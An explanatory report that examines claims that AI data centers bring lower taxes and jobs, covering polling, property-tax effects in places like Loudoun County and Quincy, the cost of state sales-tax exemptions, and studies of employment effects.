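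A better defense of the post is that opponents underrate the gains or have their facts wrong, and would unintentionally make their towns poorer. Some evidence supports this. Only 35% of adults told Pew in the summer that they had heard a lot about data centers. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) found that few people claim to know much about them. Since so few opponents live near one, most must be relying on what they have read or heard. In January, 27% of adults weren't sure how data centers affect local tax revenue, the benefit Trump put first. The Rainey Center's 31-point swing shows that a single fact about water can change many people's minds, at least while they are answering a survey.

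Pew's polling suggests that ignorance is not the main cause, though, because people who had heard more about data centers viewed them more negatively. Among adults who had heard a lot, 67% thought data centers were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. The pattern held for jobs and tax revenue too. This is not conclusive, because people who already dislike a project may read more about it, and hearing a lot is not the same as being well informed. But the results give little reason to expect publicity alone to win people over.

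Supporters can be misinformed as well. An Issues & Insights editorial (2026) defends data centers by stating that newer ones come with their own power supplies and recycle all their water, but only some projects supply their own power. The editorial also accepts that communities should make sure data centers pay for or supply their own energy and limit their noise, which implies that residents can have sensible reasons to object.

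Some opponents may also understand that they could lose some of the investment Trump promised, and accept that. In the Rainey Center's polling, 48% of voters wanted the country to put local concerns about electricity and water first, even if more data centers went overseas, while 28% wanted to make it easier to build them in the United States.

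## Can a data center lower a town's property taxes?

Data centers have helped a few places cut their property tax rates deeply, so Trump's promise of "far lower taxes" has some basis. Those local governments could tax very expensive data center equipment, and they used part of the money to lower rates. Other towns give up much of the revenue to attract a project, or spend what they collect.

### How a data center enters the tax base

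The land usually gains value first, because a site approved for a data center is worth more than a field. The building adds value as it goes up. Then the company installs servers, cooling machinery and generators, which many places tax as business personal property, meaning movable things that a business owns. Equipment is the largest part, making up 68% of investment in Virginia's data centers, compared with about 20% for construction, according to JLARC, the audit commission of Virginia's legislature. Some states do not tax business equipment as property, so towns there can tax only the land and the building.

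Servers lose value quickly, and assessors use a depreciation schedule to lower a machine's taxable value each year after its purchase. Operators typically replace servers about every five years, and the new machines start the schedule again. Tax revenue from a single data center therefore falls between upgrades, and it keeps falling if the operator doesn't replace the old machines.

The effect on a homeowner's bill depends on how the state sets up its property tax. Washington State uses a budget-based system, in which local governments decide the levy first and then derive the rate from it, according to MRSC's *Property Tax Basics*. A larger tax base therefore lowers everyone's rate automatically. The state also limits the levy. For larger districts, the 2026 limit is 101% of the earlier levy, though new construction can add to that, according to a letter to county assessors from the Washington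 Department of Revenue (2025).

Virginia's counties set a property tax rate each year. If the rate stays the same, a data center brings the county more revenue but doesn't change homeowners' bills.

A cut in state school aid can offset part of the gain. Many states give more aid to school districts with less taxable property, so a district that gains a data center receives less. In Washington State, a group reviewing school funding discussed this problem, according to OSPI's *State & Local Taxing Systems Subgroup* (2025). Members suggested temporary protection for districts where assessed value jumps, to give them time to plan for the lost aid. If a district replaces the aid with local taxes, its residents lose some of their savings.

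### A worked example

Suppose a town has a tax base of $1 billion and a levy of $10 million. The tax rate is 1%, so the owner of a $200,000 house pays $2,000. A company then builds a data center worth $1 billion, including $700 million of equipment, and the town keeps its levy at $10 million.

| Situation | Tax base | Tax rate | Bill on the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1 billion | 1.00% | $2,000 |
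| Data center pays in full | $2 billion | 0.50% | $1,000 |
| 80% abatement | $1.2 billion | 0.83% | $1,667 |
| No abatement, but the equipment has lost 80% of its value | $1.44 billion | 0.69% | $1,389 |
| No abatement, but the state does not tax equipment | $1.3 billion | 0.77% | $1,538 |
| 80% abatement, and the equipment has lost 80% of its value | $1.09 billion | 0.92% | $1,838 |

An 80% abatement cuts the homeowner's saving by two-thirds. If nobody replaces the equipment as it ages, the saving shrinks by almost two-fifths, even though the town spends no more than before.

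If officials kept the rate at 1% instead, they would have $20 million to spend and the homeowner would still pay $2,000. Residents might prefer a new school to a tax cut, but Trump promised lower taxes. If officials cut the rate but the schools lost $2 million in state aid and the town replaced it, the levy would be $12 million and the homeowner's bill would be $1,200 instead of $1,000.

In the invented town, halving the rate also cuts the data center's bill from $10 million to $5 million. An official in Louisa County, Virginia, opposes lowering the real estate rate for this reason and would rather give residents rebates, according to Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate*. If state law allowed it, the invented town could keep the old rate and use the data center's $10 million to refund every other owner's entire bill.

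The savings also depend on the size of the tax base. In a county with a $100 billion base and the same 1% rate, the same data center would cut the $2,000 bill by only about $20.

### Loudoun County, Virginia

Loudoun County, in the suburbs of Washington, D.C., is the strongest case. It has roughly 250 data centers, according to Grieve's *Trump Says AI Data Centers Make Towns 'Rich'*, and expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from them this year, according to Sowers's *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (2026). The data centers' assessed value rose from $23.7 billion to $42.3 billion in the 2025 assessments, bringing it to about a quarter of the county's tax base, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Future of Property Values and Power in Virginia's Loudoun County*.

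*Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (Rizer, 2025), the county's own presentation, shows that the real estate tax rate fell from $1.285 per $100 of assessed value in fiscal 2012 to $0.805 in fiscal 2026. It puts the saving at $3,531 a year for an average home, assessed at $735,800.

That figure probably overstates the effect of data centers, because it applies the 2012 rate to a 2025 house value. When house values rise, a county can raise the same money with a lower rate, whether or not it has data centers. Fauquier County, also in Virginia, cut its rate by 7.2 cents after a reassessment raised total assessed value by 22.3%, according to Fauquier County's *FY 2027 Adopted Budget* (2026). An owner whose house value rose by the same percentage would still pay about 13% more.

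But to replace the $1.3 billion from the rest of its 2025 tax base, Loudoun would have to add about a dollar per $100 of assessed value, more than doubling the rate. Without that revenue, the county would also have spent less, so the true saving is uncertain.

For another comparison, the table below applies neighboring counties' fiscal 2027 rates to the same $735,800 house. Loudoun's rate comes from Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*, and the others from Prince William County's *Board of County Supervisors Adopts FY2027 Budget*, Arlington County's *FY 2027 Adopted Budget* (2026), Fauquier's budget and a Fairfax document from FCTA, a taxpayers' group.

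| County | Rate per $100 | Tax on a $735,800 house |
|---|---|---|
| Loudoun | $0.805 | $5,923 |
| Prince William | $0.865 | $6,365 |
| Fauquier | $0.895 | $6,585 |
| Arlington | $1.053 | $7,748 |
| Fairfax (advertised rate) | $1.1225 | $8,259 |

The owner would pay $2,336 less in Loudoun than in Fairfax, but only $441 less than in Prince William. Fairfax and Prince William also have data centers, and the counties differ in many other ways, so these gaps do not isolate the industry's effect. Still, they suggest that Loudoun's residents have gained something.

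Property tax bills can rise even where the rate is low. Loudoun kept its rate unchanged for fiscal 2027 and cut its tax on vehicles instead. Officials expected the average homeowner's bill to rise by about $141 because house values had gone up. Leesburg, a town within Loudoun, budgeted $2.96 million in data center equipment tax, about half of it for pavement work, while the town's average residential bill rose by $33, according to the Town of Leesburg's *Leesburg Town Council Adopts Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*.

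In Prince William County, the change in homeowners' tax bills depended on the rate the supervisors chose. Potomac Local (2026) reported that in February 2026 the county executive proposed keeping the real estate rate at $0.906, which would have raised the average residential bill by about $181. The same proposal projected $549.7 million from data centers, about 28% of the general fund's tax revenue. In April the supervisors lowered the rate to $0.865, and the average bill fell by $56.

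### Quincy, Washington

Quincy, a farming town of about 8,500 people in eastern Washington, has 13 data centers. Alex Ybarra, a state representative from Quincy who argued against new rules for the industry, said they make up 57% of the town's property-tax base (Rendorio, 2026, *Washington lawmakers push to regulate data centers*). State figures show that in 2006, before data centers arrived, the ten largest taxpayers in the surrounding county owned property worth $313 million. By 2025 the top ten owned property worth $6.1 billion, and seven of them were data centers, six in Quincy.

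Those figures come from the Washington Department of Revenue's *Data Center Workgroup's Adopted Findings* (2025), which also shows that the city's levy rate fell from $3.12 per $1,000 of assessed value in 2006 to $1.97 in 2016 and $0.88 in 2025, a drop of 72%. The department's *Data Center Workgroup* (2025) shows that the workgroup had members from Microsoft, Amazon and the industry's trade association, so its praise for data centers needs some caution, though the rates are easier to check.

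Grieve's article describes this as a cut of about 70% in Quincy's property taxes, which overstates it because the city levy is only one part of a homeowner's bill. Across Washington, the average total rate in 2025 was $8.96 per $1,000, and schools accounted for 56.3% of all levies, according to the Washington Department of Revenue's *Property Tax Levies Due in 2025* (2025). On a $300,000 house, the fall in Quincy's city rate saves about $673 a year, or about a quarter of the roughly $2,700 the owner would owe in total at the statewide average rate.

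In East Wenatchee, another Washington town with a cluster of data centers, the property tax rate on one parcel fell about 20%, from $9.82 per $1,000 of assessed value in 2023 to $7.82 in 2025. That rate appears to combine all local taxes. One parcel over two years is weak evidence, but the drop is consistent with how Washington's system works.

Quincy put much of its gain into public spending. Between 1998 and 2018, the value of property in the city grew about twelvefold, from $217 million to $2.7 billion, while annual property tax revenue grew fivefold, from $839,300 to $4.29 million, according to HeraldNet. Because property values grew faster than revenue, the city could spend more and still lower its tax rate. It built a new wastewater plant, a city hall and a fire station. About 80% of its streets now have sidewalks, up from 5%. Ybarra said that data centers were paying $25 million of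 a $44 million school levy, so residents were paying less than half of it.

### Abatements and discount rates

Hermiston, Oregon, agreed in 2019 to let Amazon pay fees instead of property tax for 15 years. The city has not cut residents' property taxes. It has spent Amazon's money on public buildings, including $10 million to rebuild its city hall after a fire and $3 million to renovate its library. Hermiston's assistant city manager, Mark Morgan, told Grieve that Amazon came because of the exemption, and that a city cannot give away revenue "we never had in the first place".

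His argument is sound if Amazon would have gone elsewhere without the abatement. In the invented town, a homeowner is $333 a year better off with a heavily abated data center than with none. But if the company would have come anyway, the abatement costs the homeowner $667 a year. While the abatement lasts, the town gains on average only if there is more than a two-in-three chance that the company came because of it.

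The general evidence suggests the odds are usually worse than that. *Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements* (Hill, 2026), a draft paper for the American Institute for Economic Research, cites a review of 34 estimates of how often incentives change a company's decision. The central estimate was about 12%. The estimates cover business incentives broadly, and a data center company choosing between two similar sites may be easier to sway. Still, Quincy attracted its data centers even though Washington has no property-tax incentive for them. The state does exempt some of their equipment from sales tax.

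A local government can also give up revenue by setting a very low tax rate on equipment. JLARC calculated that Virginia localities would collect between $0.4 million and $10.8 million over five years from the same $150 million of computer equipment. Ashley's *Virginia priced the same data center* gives figures of $8.0 million for Fairfax and $0.5 million for Chesterfield County. Chesterfield's rate is 24 cents per $100, compared with $4.15 in Loudoun.

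Ashley argues that the discount does not attract data centers, since they are concentrated in counties with high rates. That goes a little too far, because northern Virginia has fiber networks and nearby customers that other counties lack. But a low rate cannot make up for everything a county is missing. JLARC found that many distressed areas lack large, flat sites near high-voltage transmission lines.

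Local governments can limit this kind of competition. Five localities around Fredericksburg, Virginia, agreed to tax equipment at the same rate of $1.25 per $100, as the Fredericksburg Free Press reported, so none of them can undercut its neighbors. Prince William raised its rate from $3.70 to $4.15 for fiscal 2026, and its budget director expected the increase to raise another $18 million, according to WTOP's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers* (2025).

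Companies may also be asking for less tax relief. Jared Walczak, a tax policy consultant, told Grieve that abatements were much less common than a decade ago. Microsoft turned down all property-tax abatements in St. Joseph County, Indiana, in early 2026, according to AM 570 The Answer's *Cautionary advice to governments granting overzealous tax breaks*, in line with the promise it made that January.

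A local government can sometimes cut property taxes sharply even after giving a data center an abatement. Effingham County, Georgia, offered OpenAI a 50% abatement for 15 years on a planned $20 billion data center. County commissioners then approved their part of a plan to cut the average household's property tax by an estimated 40%. The project is so large for a midsize county that OpenAI would be the biggest taxpayer even at half the usual tax. But construction will not begin until about 2028, and money from the land sale is helping to pay for the first tax cut, so it is not yet clear whether the data center's taxes will sustain it.

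### Depending on one industry

Data centers provided 31% of Loudoun's local tax revenue in fiscal 2023, by JLARC's count. They account for 45% of local taxes in the fiscal 2027 budget, and for 69% of the increase, according to *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), an analysis by the civic group Loudoun Coalition. The two calculations may differ in what they include, but the county clearly relies more on the industry now.

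Loudoun County has already had trouble predicting the revenue. One year it overestimated its funding because companies upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected, mainly due to problems with the electricity grid, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*. The next year the county made a more cautious estimate, which was too low.

Loudoun has had to keep approving new data centers to maintain its tax revenue because the equipment in them loses value over time, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026). Residents are making that harder. One retired teacher said she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to stop the projects. Since March 2025, new data centers have needed special approval from the county's elected board.

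Loudoun set up a reserve called the Revenue Stabilization Fund in 2023. The proposed budget for fiscal 2026 added $47.7 million to it, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. That addition would not cover a 10% fall in data center revenue, which would cost the county about $130 million a year. Replacing that money from the 2025 tax base would mean raising the property tax rate by nearly 8 cents per $100 of assessed value, or about $560 a year on the average home. The county could also cut spending, but departmental budgets have grown by an average of 10% a year since fiscal 2023, according to Loudoun Coalition, and residents get used to the services those budgets pay for.

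Data centers need few local services. They employ far fewer people than a factory or warehouse of similar size, so they add little traffic and few children to local schools, as officials in Virginia told JLARC. That gives them an advantage over housing, which brings in tax revenue but also adds students. But data centers still create some costs. Participants at a symposium described in Brookings' *The local implications of data centers for rural communities in the US* (2026) asked how towns should weigh early revenue against long-term obligations for water systems, emergency services and other infrastructure. They also left open which kinds of revenue would last 20 or 30 years. Loudoun's experience can't fully settle that question because so much of its tax base is new.

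### How typical are the successes?

Few places have matched Loudoun or Quincy. Grieve found that coverage keeps returning to the same examples because residents have received major property tax relief in only a few places so far. The evidence for one of them, DeKalb, Illinois, is the city's own claim that homeowners would pay twice as much without Meta's campus.

JLARC compared only five Virginia localities, all with relatively mature data center markets. Data centers' share of local revenue ranged from less than 1% to Loudoun's 31%. In Prince William, the second-largest market, the share was 7% in fiscal 2023 and is projected to be about four times that in fiscal 2027, although the two figures may not use the same definition of revenue. A county's share can therefore change quickly while companies are still building.

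Good evidence on tax rates across many counties is lacking. Hill planned to estimate how data centers affect the tax base in a large set of counties, but the May 2026 draft did not yet include those results. rickecon's post *Introducing DataCenterAtlas.org*, which announces a tool for comparing counties, reports that property-tax revenue can be sizable even where exemptions are large. That supports the case that data centers bring in money, but it doesn't show whether local governments will use the money to lower the tax rate.

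Residents may also fail to notice the benefit. Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026), in *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, call data centers' tax payments "largely invisible to residents", who see neither how much the companies pay nor what the money buys. A Loudoun homeowner whose bill rose by $141 can't see what she would owe if the data centers had never come. This supports the industry's argument that people underrate the gains.

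Trump's promise of "far lower taxes" describes Loudoun's property tax rate and Quincy's city property tax levy fairly well, but it is a poor forecast for an average town. A large project that pays full tax in a small community can cut property tax bills substantially. Residents may see little or no cut if the project gets a generous abatement, its equipment is taxed at a low rate, or the council prefers to spend the money. Trump's promise did not account for any of these conditions.

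## What do tax breaks for data centers cost the states?

Most states let data centers buy servers and other equipment without paying sales tax. In Virginia, this exemption saved data center companies $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025. The state's actual loss depends on what share of the data centers companies would have built there without the exemption. Official estimates of that share for Virginia and Georgia range from zero to 70%.

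### How the exemption works

Virginia's exemption covers servers, network gear, cooling equipment and backup generators, but not the building. It is worth about 5.9% of the equipment's price, or $59,000 on a $1 million purchase. According to *Data Centers in Virginia*, a 2024 study by the state audit commission (JLARC), a typical data center that costs $250 million to $325 million to build and equip saves $9 million to $15.5 million at the start. The company saves again when it replaces its servers every five years.

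The cost can grow without a new vote because the law sets the conditions for claiming the exemption but doesn't limit the total. Virginia's first exemption, approved in 2008, was expected to cost about $1.5 million a year, according to Popular Information's *How data centers are blowing a hole in state budgets*. Companies' tax-free purchases rose from $21.7 billion in fiscal 2024 to $33.2 billion in fiscal 2025, and their tax savings rose by half.

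Most of the benefit to Virginia's economy comes during construction, but the exemption continues for years afterward. JLARC suggested a partial exemption as one way to address this. Taxing the equipment at 1%, instead of the usual state rate of 4.3%, would have raised about $160 million in fiscal 2023.

### Which states offer one, and on what terms

In 2024 JLARC counted 34 states with a sales-tax exemption for data centers and four more with no sales tax. *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) counts 40 states with some kind of subsidy, including property-tax breaks and special utility rates. CBPP, the research group that published it, wants states to repeal the tax breaks.

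States usually require a minimum investment and a minimum number of jobs. In the table, the figures for Virginia come from JLARC, and those for the other three states come from *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a University of Georgia study for the state's auditors.

| State | Minimum investment | Minimum jobs | Exemption ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $150 million | 50 | 2035 |
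| Georgia, counties with over 50,000 people | $250 million | 25 | 2033 |
| Georgia, counties with under 30,000 people | $25 million | 5 | 2033 |
| South Carolina | $50 million | 25 | No end date |
| Mississippi | $20 million | 20 | No end date |

Virginia has lower thresholds in poorer areas and lets companies that invest at least $35 billion and create enough jobs keep the exemption until 2040 or 2050. Nationwide, companies can usually count on their tax breaks for 10 to 30 years, according to Tech Brew's *The data center pitch vs. the numbers*.

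These conditions exclude few of the biggest projects, which cost billions of dollars. Florida has gone further and since August 2025 has limited its exemption to data centers of at least 100 megawatts.

### What Virginia gets back

JLARC's December 2024 study found that Virginia got back 48 cents in state revenue for each dollar of state sales tax it gave up, compared with 41 cents for the state's average business incentive. According to Tech Brew, the 48 cents is an average for 2014 to 2023 and includes personal income tax, corporate tax and sales tax on non-exempt purchases. It leaves out the property tax that counties collect.

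JLARC had to estimate how much companies would have built in Virginia without the exemption, and it acknowledged that nobody can determine this precisely. In a 2019 review, it estimated that 90% of the investment would not have been made in Virginia without the exemption, citing competition between states. A more recent JLARC analysis used a figure as high as 100%, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026).

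Tech Brew's conclusion that Virginia loses 52 cents on the dollar is too simple, because the state could not have taxed servers that a company would otherwise have installed in Ohio. Suppose a state exempts data centers from $100 million in sales tax and they pay $48 million in other state taxes. Before any spending on services for them, the state is $48 million better off if they all came because of the exemption, and $100 million worse off if they would all have come anyway. It breaks even if about two-thirds of the investment depended on the exemption.

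In 2022 a study for Georgia borrowed JLARC's 90% figure because the state had little data of its own. Three years later, Justice and Shepherd had state records on 34 data centers and a database of facilities across the country. Using a statistical model that allowed for competing exemptions in neighboring states, they attributed only 30% of data center construction in Georgia to the exemption.

On that basis, they estimated that Georgia would give up $474 million in state revenue in 2025 and get back about $42 million, or 9 cents on the dollar. They counted the whole exemption as a cost, including tax on the 30% of projects that would not have come without it. Excluding that tax, the state would still lose about $290 million.

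Justice and Shepherd caution that no model can include everything that affects a company's choice, and Virginia may differ from Georgia. But their estimate has a firmer basis than the 90% assumption. They also give a plausible reason for the change: exemptions may become less effective as more states compete for the same projects.

### How much states are giving up now

The Virginia Department of Taxation put the companies' savings at $1.29 billion in fiscal 2024 and $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025, based on company-reported figures that the state did not check. Both totals include local and regional sales tax. The part from the state's 4.3% sales tax would be about $1.4 billion in fiscal 2025. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* gives a figure of $1.6 billion, which Tech Brew also uses and which falls between that amount and the $1.94 billion total.

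Some of the apparent growth in cost comes from better records. Virginia once estimated the cost at $80 million to $100 million a year, but the estimates rose to between $412 million and $685 million after companies had to report more, according to JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2024*. A few companies get most of the benefit. JLARC's study of data centers found that about 30 companies and their tenants saved $928.6 million in fiscal 2023, but half of the companies saved $5.4 million or less.

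The main national estimates come from Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that tracks business incentives. In April 2025 it found that ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year: Texas, Virginia, Illinois, Georgia, Iowa, Nevada, Ohio, Minnesota, Washington and Tennessee. Bloomberg Government's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (2025) reported that together they gave up about $3.1 billion. A year later, the group's figures for Texas, Virginia and Georgia had each reached at least $1 billion, according to News From The States.

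The figure for Georgia is more than twice Justice and Shepherd's estimate for 2025. Much of the difference may be because they counted only state revenue, while Georgia's exemption also covers local sales tax.

States have underestimated these costs. Texas raised its estimate for fiscal 2025 from $130 million to $1 billion within 23 months, according to Good Jobs First (2025). The group has also published a $3.3 billion projection for Texas. In Ohio, Governor Mike DeWine revealed that the state's exemption had cost $1.6 billion, not the projected $136 million, according to TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions*.

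The national total is probably higher than the published figures, because 14 states do not disclose their losses. Pennsylvania's revenue department doesn't know how much the state's exemption costs because, officials say, the law doesn't require buyers or sellers to report exempt purchases, according to Spotlight PA (2026).

### Do exemptions attract data centers?

In a Brookings study, the economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright found that state incentives equaled about 2% of what companies spent on construction in counties with hyperscale facilities, and 62% in counties with colocation facilities. They concluded that power, land and fiber networks, not tax breaks, decide where hyperscale facilities go. Tax breaks may matter more for colocation facilities, but Bahar and Wright found that these bring fewer jobs.

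The 2% figure is good evidence that incentives are small compared with other costs, but it doesn't prove they have no effect. On a $2 billion project, 2% is $40 million, which could sway a company choosing between two sites with equally good power and land.

Companies told JLARC that the exemption was a key consideration and that without it they would build only what was "absolutely necessary" in Virginia. They had an interest in saying so, since the legislature was deciding whether to extend the exemption. JLARC found that every major data center market in the United States was in a state with an exemption or no sales tax, except those in California and northern New Jersey. Both are small for places so close to Silicon Valley and New York City. This supports the industry's case, but expensive land and electricity could also have kept those markets small.

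Virginia's history provides another argument for exemptions. *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (Walczak 2026), a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, says that by the late 2000s the state was losing projects to North Carolina and others despite its excellent networks, and that it recovered after introducing its exemption. Few states had exemptions then, so Virginia's gave it an advantage that a new exemption would not give a state today. A state could still lose projects if it dropped its exemption while most others kept theirs. If many states dropped theirs together, companies would have less reason to move, but their costs would rise. TechRadar cites an estimate that losing the exemptions could raise costs by more than 7%.

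Walczak also disputes that the exemption is a subsidy, because sales tax is meant to fall on what consumers buy, and a server, like a factory machine, is equipment for producing something else. If a state taxes both the server and the product a business makes with it, consumers pay tax on top of tax. By his count, 46 states either have no sales tax or exempt manufacturing machinery automatically, without requiring jobs or investment. Only two automatically exempt equipment for all data centers. JLARC agreed that the exemption fits the usual principle of not taxing business equipment.

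This is a strong argument against taxing servers while exempting factory machines, but a tax rule can be fair to the industry and still leave the state with less revenue than it expected. Taxpayers must then make up the shortfall or accept fewer services.

### How a county can gain while its state loses

In Virginia, the state bears most of the cost of the exemption, while local governments get most of the revenue from data centers. Companies saved $3.23 billion in sales tax on equipment they bought in fiscal 2024 and 2025, and the state's share of that was about $2.4 billion. The state's economic development agency expected the companies' projects to bring the state $1.72 billion in revenue over five years and local governments $3.63 billion, mainly from property tax.

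The two together exceed the exemption's cost by $2.1 billion, which the agency presents as a positive return. The agency also administers the exemption and recruits companies to Virginia, so it has an interest in a favorable result, although outside academics reviewed its model. Even by the agency's figures, the state collects less than it gives up through the exemption.

The effect on taxpayers depends on where they live. If companies would have built everything in Virginia anyway, the state's share of the exemption in fiscal 2025 cost about $160 for each of its roughly 8.8 million residents, through higher taxes or reduced services. A homeowner in Loudoun County could easily save more than that on property tax, while one in a county without data centers would bear the same cost and get no local tax cut. If the exemption did attract most of the projects, the state could gain overall, but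 the gains would still go mainly to the counties that host them.

Trump promised communities "far lower taxes," so a loss to the state doesn't disprove his claim. But taxpayers elsewhere in the state may be paying for some of a host community's gain, which his post did not mention.

### Which states cut their exemptions in 2026

Legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict tax breaks for data centers, but only eight states passed one, according to CBPP. Maine was the only state to repeal all of its data center tax breaks. Oregon paused its subsidies pending a study, and Alabama shortened how long companies can use its tax breaks. Arizona adopted a three-year moratorium on its tax exemption, according to TechRadar.

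Four governors acted on their own. The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their states' data center tax breaks, and Nebraska's governor blocked data centers from the state's main business incentive program. TechRadar says Ohio's exemption was repealed, but CBPP and Walczak both say the governor paused it. A pause is easier to reverse than a change in the law.

In Virginia, a group of senators tried to end the sales tax exemption for data centers and held up the state budget until the last week before the deadline, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*. Legislators kept the exemption but added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity data centers use. A 62-megawatt data center, the average for large projects now in planning, would pay about $6 million a year at full power, roughly what it would save in sales tax on $100 million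 of equipment.

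## How many jobs do data centers create?

A large data center takes thousands of workers to build, but usually only dozens or hundreds to run. Trump's promise of "jobs all over the place" could cover both groups, as well as indirect jobs, such as those at the data center's suppliers or in shops where its workers spend their pay. Companies announce how many people they expect to employ during and after construction, so those numbers are fairly easy to find. Nobody can simply count the indirect jobs, and economists disagree about them much more.

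### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

In February 2026 Meta began building a 1-gigawatt campus in Lebanon, Indiana, that will cost more than $10 billion. The company expects to need more than 4,000 construction workers at the peak and about 300 people once the campus is running. These figures appear in both Meta's announcement (2026) and IEDC's *Gov. Braun Breaks Ground on $10B Meta Data Center Campus* (2026), a release from Indiana's economic development agency. The investment comes to roughly $33 million for each permanent job.

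The table compares Lebanon with three other Meta campuses. The El Paso figures come from Skinner (2026), *How many jobs do data centers create?*, and the Hyperion figures from the state's original announcement, Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana*. The Nebraska figures come from the trade magazine Site Selection, which published them alongside *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*, an article by Bahar and Wright, the two economists who studied state incentives.

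| Meta campus | Investment | Construction workers at peak | Permanent jobs | Investment per permanent job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, Indiana | Over $10 billion | Over 4,000 | About 300 | $33 million |
| El Paso, Texas | $10 billion | Over 4,000 | Over 300 | $33 million |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (original plan) | $10 billion | 5,000 | 500 or more | $20 million |
| Sarpy County, Nebraska | Over $2.5 billion | Over 1,300 | Over 300 | $8 million |

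Only the Nebraska campus, which Meta began in 2017, has already created its permanent jobs, while those at the other sites are still promised. Nebraska has about as many permanent workers as Meta plans for Lebanon, at a quarter of the cost, probably in part because AI chips have made data centers much more expensive to equip. The Hyperion figures are out of date, since Meta is now committing more than $50 billion there.

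Other companies promise more jobs per dollar. Amazon plans to spend $25 billion in Mississippi and create 2,000 jobs, according to Skinner, or one for every $12.5 million. Oracle (2026) says a typical AI site has more than 1,000 permanent jobs, but only as operations "begin, grow, and evolve over time".

The peak number of construction workers doesn't show how long the work lasts. Suppose construction in Lebanon takes four years and employs an average of 2,000 people. That would be 8,000 worker-years, which 300 permanent employees would need almost 27 years to match. Construction jobs are temporary, but they could still be most of the work a data center ever provides.

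### Why so few people run such an expensive building

IT equipment accounts for 73% of the initial cost of a typical $215.5 million data center, according to a cost breakdown published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025). Running the data center costs another $18.5 million a year, including $7.4 million for power and $2.8 million for staff. If each employee costs the company $100,000 a year, the staff budget pays for 28 people.

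A data center's servers do the computing, and engineers can manage their software from another city. The operator needs people on site to replace failed parts, maintain the power and cooling equipment, monitor the network and guard the building. Some of them have to be there at all hours, but the operator doesn't need ten times as many people when each server costs ten times as much.

*Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) estimates that a hyperscale campus typically costs $500 million to $2 billion and employs 50 to 200 operations staff on site. These small staffs help explain why states ask for so few jobs in return for tax breaks. Virginia, for example, sets a minimum of 50.

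*The Error of Generalizing Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts* (2026), a paper on data centers in Brazil and elsewhere, argues that counting the people who work in a data center misses its purpose, which is to provide computing for other businesses that also employ people. This argument is reasonable for a country deciding whether it needs data centers, but weaker for a town deciding whether to host one, because a hospital or a bank can usually use a data center hundreds of miles away.

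### Companies choose counties that are already growing

Comparing employment in counties with and without data centers can give a misleading estimate of how many jobs they create, directly and indirectly. Companies look for counties with power, fiber lines and suitable land, and they have often picked places where the economy was already doing well.

Between 2003 and 2007, employment grew by 13.6% in counties that would later get their first large data center and by 7.8% in other counties, according to the May 2026 version of a paper by Bahar and Wright. A standard comparison suggested that data centers raised private employment by 15%. The estimate fell to between 4% and 5% once Bahar and Wright accounted for the earlier growth, so about two-thirds of the apparent gain came from which counties got data centers.

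They allowed for it with a method called synthetic control. For each of 93 host counties, they built a weighted mix of counties without large data centers whose employment had followed the same path in the years before the host county's first data center opened. They treated any later gap in employment as the effect of the data center. Six years after the opening, the median host county had about 4,400 more private-sector jobs than its comparison group. Wages were about 3% higher, and the change in home prices was too small to distinguish from chance.

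A gain of 4,400 jobs is hard to explain with a campus that employs at most 200 people, since each of those jobs would have to create 21 others. The paper cites research by the economist Enrico Moretti, who found that a new job in an industry that sells outside the area creates about 1.6 other local jobs, and more in high technology. About half of the host counties got more than one large data center, which explains some of the difference. For a typical county with only hyperscale data centers, Bahar and Wright calculated a more ordinary ratio of about 2.3, though this depended on their staffing assumptions.

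Bahar and Wright now compare places where a company built a data center with places where a company announced one and then cancelled it. Both kinds of place had passed a company's tests for land, power and growth, so they should resemble each other more closely than host counties resemble the rest of the country. The revised results, in a Brookings summary, cover about 1,500 data centers and 52 cancelled projects.

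Over the first decade, employment in data processing rose by 56% and employment in telecommunications by 43%. These are small industries in most counties, so the gains come to only about 100 to 200 jobs in a typical host county. Wages did not change. Home prices rose by 2% to 5%, or $6,000 to $15,000 on a $300,000 house. This benefits homeowners, but renters are worse off if they have to pay more for housing on the same wages.

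The earlier estimate of 4,400 jobs covers every private industry, while the later estimate of 100 to 200 covers data processing and telecommunications, so the two are not directly comparable. The closest earlier figure is a gain of about 500 jobs in the information sector, which includes both industries. The estimate for technology jobs therefore fell by more than half, and the summary gives no new estimate for all jobs.

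Some of the technology jobs are at the data centers themselves. Bahar and Wright (2026) attributed the growth in data processing to people the operators employed on site, in *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?*, a note on the May version. The revised summary reports gains in telecommunications only around hyperscale facilities, which need fiber connections and network operations centers. The tenants of colocation facilities may keep their staff far away.

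The new comparison also has weaknesses: it includes only 52 cancelled projects, and the reasons for the cancellations could bias the result. If companies gave up on some counties because the grid had no spare power, those counties may have had trouble attracting other employers too, which would make data centers look more beneficial than they are. If residents of prosperous counties were better at blocking projects, data centers would look less beneficial than they are.

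### Larger estimates for all jobs

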